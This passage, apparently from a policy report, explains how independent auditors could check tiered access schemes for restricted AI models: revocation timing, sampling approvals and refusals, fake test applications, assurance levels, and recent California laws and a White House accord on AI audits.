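Revocation has to reach every link in the chain of access, including copies of credentials and any products the company has built on the model. On 12 June, AWS removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic asked it to, which showed that a developer can withdraw a model from an entire cloud. Removing one user is harder, because the developer may not know the person exists. The developer can order the company to remove them, or suspend the whole company if it doesn't.

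Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo every change customers made to get it. After the June withdrawal, companies that had turned on data sharing for Fable 5 had to restore their earlier settings themselves. A developer can find such gaps before an emergency by creating a test user at a cooperating customer, ordering the user's removal, and timing how long each of the user's logins, keys and tools keeps working.

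## How a tiered access scheme can be audited

Withdrawing a test user's approval and timing how long they keep access is a small audit, because it compares what happened with what the rules require. In a full audit, an independent auditor examines evidence about the whole scheme against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A cloud host that admits customers on a developer's approval could use the report to check the developer's claims, provided the host knew which question the auditor had answered.

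### Adequate rules, obedient staff and less misuse

An auditor can ask whether the access rules are adequate, whether staff follow them, and whether they reduce misuse. A scheme can do well on one question and badly on another. If OpenAI collected a single sign-on attestation from every organisation required to provide one, its staff would have followed the rule, but a thief could still gain access through a customer's help desk.

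The auditor judges whether the rules are adequate by comparing them with the ways people might get around them and with the rules other gatekeepers use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison for twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risk, scoring each plan on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best plan scored 34% and the median was 18%. A plan that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

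These scores cover what companies have written down, so a low one doesn't show that a company vets its users badly. But Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Such wording would make access harder to audit, because it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept a commitment phrased that way.

Auditors can use files, logs and tests to check whether staff follow the rules, but showing that the rules reduce misuse is much harder. If a developer detects little misuse, its vetting may be working, its monitoring may be failing, or few criminals may have applied.

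Even an experiment might not settle the matter. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and the check admits 5% of malicious applicants. If the developer let a random half of the applicants skip the check, an average of 5 malicious users would get in through the unchecked half and 0.25 through the other. If monitoring caught one in five malicious users, it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of catching nobody from the unchecked half. The developer might therefore learn nothing despite having deliberately let attackers in. An auditor usually has to work backwards from known incidents, asking which check should have stopped each one and whether the attacker needed the restricted model at all.

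### An audit programme

Suppose a developer approved 5,000 applicants in half a year and refused 1,000. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.

The auditor settles the criteria before opening any files. It judges an approval granted in August by the rules in force then, and separately checks whether the customer still qualifies under the current rules. It can audit a specific rule, such as a requirement that a firm employ two certified testers, as written. If a rule says only that an applicant must be "suitable", the auditor asks the developer to write down what its reviewers look for. It should also obtain every earlier version of the rules, since Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly justifying the change.

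Next, the auditor compares the list of approvals with a list of every account that can call the model. Any account that appears only on the second list needs an explanation. The Discord group that reportedly used Mythos Preview would not have been on the list of approvals, so a sample of approvals could not have found it. The auditor then draws 300 approvals and 100 refusals at random. It makes the selection itself because the developer might choose its best-documented files.

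The auditor traces each decision to the evidence the reviewer had at the time. Two people should read each file separately and discuss any disagreement, because some cases require judgement. They should count missing evidence separately from false evidence, because a reviewer who accepted an excellent forgery may have followed every rule. A reviewer who approved a testing team without proof that it existed broke the rules, even if the team was real.

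The auditor looks for forgeries by checking attestations with their issuers, using contact details it found itself. For the software company, it would phone the payroll supplier about the permission letter and ask the certifying body about the testers' certificates. Some issuers won't reply. Suppose issuers confirm the evidence for 270 of the 300 sampled approvals, deny it for 5, and never answer about the other 25. Then between 5 and 30 of the approvals, or 1.7% to 10%, rest on false evidence. Reporting only the lower figure would assume that the evidence for all 25 unanswered cases is genuine.

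An auditor can submit fake applications to see how reviewers handle deception. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) used fake companies to test controls on the sale of radioactive materials. A few people at the developer have to authorise the test and keep it secret from the reviewers. The auditor then invents applicants with one flaw each, such as a lookalike web domain or a lapsed certificate. The auditor should not use a real person's identity, and should give up any access it gains without using it. Some of the invented applicants should qualify but look unusual, such as a small firm from a country with unfamiliar registration papers, because reviewers can also be too suspicious. If the auditor submits 20 flawed applications and the reviewers reject them all, the true pass rate for similar applications could still be as high as 14%.

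Removing a test user shows how quickly the systems revoke access when everyone is prepared. To measure the delay under ordinary conditions, the auditor can take real employees' departure dates from customers' staff records and search the model's logs for later requests from their accounts. The result depends on when the measurement starts. The contractor in the earlier example kept her access for 11 days after she left, but a test that began when the administrator removed her would have recorded only seven.

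The auditor also compares what sampled users did with what the developer approved. The software company may use the model only on its own systems, so requests that name a client's server need an explanation. Software can flag these requests, but a person has to read them because many will be innocent. If requests are subject to zero data retention, there may be nothing to read, and the auditor should say so in the report rather than record that it found no violations.

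Finally, the auditor repeats the exercise at an intermediary. It compares the AWS accounts that can call the restricted model with OpenAI's current approvals, and the people the software company has enabled with its list of security staff. An audit that stops at the developer misses these checks, much as a SOC 2 report can leave out the supplier's own suppliers. AWS and the company would have to agree to be examined, so a developer should put the right to audit in its contracts before it lets anyone else pass on access.

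### Five measures

The programme produces five figures that a relying host could compare from one year to the next.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful grants | Sampled approvals that did not meet the rules on the day, divided by all sampled approvals | Forgeries that also fool the auditor |
| Wrongful refusals | Sampled refusals of applicants who did meet the rules, divided by all sampled refusals | Honest applicants who gave up before a decision |
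| Stale approvals | Sampled current approvals whose supporting facts have changed or expired, divided by all sampled current approvals | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Revocation time | Time from the event that should end access until the last login, key or tool stops working | A late start to the clock, or an average that hides the slowest cases |
| Monitorable share | Requests to the restricted model that someone other than the user can inspect, divided by all such requests | Records that people could read but never do |

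The number of wrongful grants means little without the rate of wrongful refusals, because a developer can reduce wrongful grants to zero by refusing everyone. If 10% of 1,000 refusals were wrongful, the developer turned away 100 people who qualified.

The comparison of use with purpose is more informative when a larger share of requests can be monitored. If the auditor could inspect only 30% of requests, a finding of no violations would not cover the other 70%. The auditor should also report who can inspect the requests, since under some of the newer monitoring systems only the customer can.

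### What 300 clean files can show

Suppose the auditor finds nothing wrong with any of the 300 approvals. If a share *p* of all approvals were wrongful, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be about

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of approvals are wrongful. Statisticians call this 3/*n* limit, which also applied to blocked attacks earlier, the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the auditor had found one wrongful approval among the 300, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

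A limit of 1% still allows up to 50 wrongful grants among 5,000 approvals. Most of these might go to honest people with poor paperwork. But if one wrongful grant in a hundred went to someone malicious, 0.01% of approved users would be malicious. That is ten times the threshold in the earlier example, where the harm from a malicious user was 100,000 times the benefit from an honest one.

If only one of the 5,000 approved users is dangerous, a sample of 300 has a 6% chance of including that person's file. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would have to examine 4,750 files, and would still have to recognise the problem. If auditors notice only half of all wrongful grants, the upper limit that a clean sample puts on the rate of wrongful grants doubles from 1% to 2%. Reading more files doesn't help detect a forgery that no auditor would recognise.

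A clean sample is therefore good evidence that reviewers do their jobs, but it does little to show that nobody dangerous has access. The auditor can get stronger evidence for the most dangerous tier by checking every approval in it. If 100 of the 5,000 approvals are for that tier, checking them all takes a third as much work as the random sample.

### Four levels of assurance

A host that receives an audit report also needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of the most advanced AI companies. The last column of the table shows how each level applies to access decisions, assuming that the audit covered those decisions and the auditor reported no serious problems.

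| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What a relying host may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with use of the model, some internal documents and the company's written statements | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documents, and basic failures of safeguards | The developer has written access rules, and the tested safeguards have no obvious failures |
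| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Carelessness, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Staff probably follow the rules, if the sample was representative and the developer hid nothing |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Staff still follow the rules, and the auditor would probably notice an important change |
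| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception by the company | The developer's account of its decisions is reliable even if it had wanted to mislead |

The audit programme described above is closest to AAL-2, because the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the developer's statements at face value, so a host that relies on the report is still largely relying on the developer.

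Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, given enough investment. Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. An audit of access decisions alone would probably cost less, since much of the work is reading files and phoning people.

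The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusions about the developer, not confidence in the developer's customers. A fraudulent company can deceive an honest developer, so even an AAL-4 auditor could correctly report that staff had followed every rule when they approved an impostor. A host with an AAL-4 report would therefore still have reason to watch for misuse.

An audit of access decisions may stay accurate for longer than a test of a model. Ball argues that regulators should focus on companies instead of models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly. A review team's habits change more slowly, though new eligibility rules can still make recent findings obsolete.

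### What current laws and commitments cover

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that begin to regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency will set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars unregistered ones from conducting the audits it covers. Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers and deployers do not need an audit to operate in the state.

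Both laws concern audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. None of the California laws described here directly requires a developer to vet its users, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish and implement a safety framework. If a developer's framework lists user vetting among its safeguards, an auditor could probably examine access decisions on that basis. Otherwise, the auditor may have no reason to examine them.

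AB 1405 offers another way to audit a tiered access scheme. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), each audit report must describe the audit's limits and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. A developer's access rules might count as such standards. A host could at least learn from the description of limits whether the auditor had examined those rules.

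An audit may also matter in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier draft, like Ball's proposal, would have protected certified developers by presuming they had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The provision also applies to defendants who merely used a system, so the software company could cite an audit of its own controls. It is less clear whether an audit of OpenAI would help the software company.

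On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. Its criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027 and the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on tougher measures, which TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists as auditors embedded in the laboratories, outside verification of companies' safety filings, a tested "kill switch" for advanced models, and wider incident reporting.

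The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) includes in its background apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to make biological weapons. Access controls are meant to stop such people, but none of the four proposals is specifically about who gets access. Embedded auditors could still help, because they could watch reviewers make decisions, including any exception for an important customer, whereas a visiting auditor sees only the file. Embedded auditors would not see what happens at AWS or inside a customer's company unless their remit extended there.

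The White House accord of 29 September covers access even less directly. President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Under the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". These controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment and prevent models from hacking other systems. The quoted commitments do not mention vetting users.

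The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". A company could choose to include access decisions in the external audit. Unless the company says it has done so, a host should assume that a report under the accord covers only the company's wider safety practices.

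### Independence, confidentiality and box-ticking

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. SB 813 lets verification organisations accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. AB 1405 forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work or to assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. According to the law's official summary, as published by CalMatters, auditors also may not seek a job with the company during the audit or retaliate against whistleblowers.

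These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor paid a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire it again. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. In an access scheme, the cloud hosts and large customers that rely on approvals could jointly choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The paper's proposals would create work for organisations like METR and Apollo Research, where some of its contributors work, but this one would also subject those organisations to inspection.

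Confidentiality is a bigger problem for access audits than for most model tests because the files contain passports and clients' contracts, and the prompts may describe unfixed flaws. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could accidentally carry one company's secrets to another. They point to precautions from other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements and on-site reading rooms.

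An access auditor can also limit what it sees and discloses. It can draw its sample from a list of pseudonyms, open only the sampled files, read them on the developer's premises, and publish only totals. California's rule for verification organisations' own annual reports would also be useful. They may redact secrets, but must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. For example, a host needs to know that the auditor left out all zero-retention customers, but not who those customers are.

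The last objection is that companies will learn to pass audits without becoming safer. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws on related grounds, arguing that the state was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. Rules written too early could focus audits on whatever is easiest to count. SB 813 partly answers the objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to revise them regularly. But it also directs the agency to accept earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements. If the agency applied that test loosely, a company could reuse a SOC 2 report whose author never looked at how the company vets users.

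Test applications are the best protection against box-ticking, because reviewers don't know which applicants are fake and so can't prepare the paperwork for them. The auditor should change the flaws in these applications each time and choose its own measures, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Some box-ticking checks are still useful. A check that every approval has an expiry date is easy to pass, but it prevents a common kind of failure.

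### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a few results that an auditor could use. But OpenAI's account of its verification error covers only one fault in one check, and Anthropic's test of its tiers covers how the model behaves, not how users are chosen. The companies' guides don't give the numbers of refusals, removals and cases of misuse that an auditor would want.

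Either company could publish the five measures twice a year without naming a customer. It would also need to report who did the audit, how many files they read, how many issuers never replied, and which hosts they examined. If the report showed that nobody had checked approvals passed on through Bedrock, AWS would know it had to arrange that part of the audit itself.
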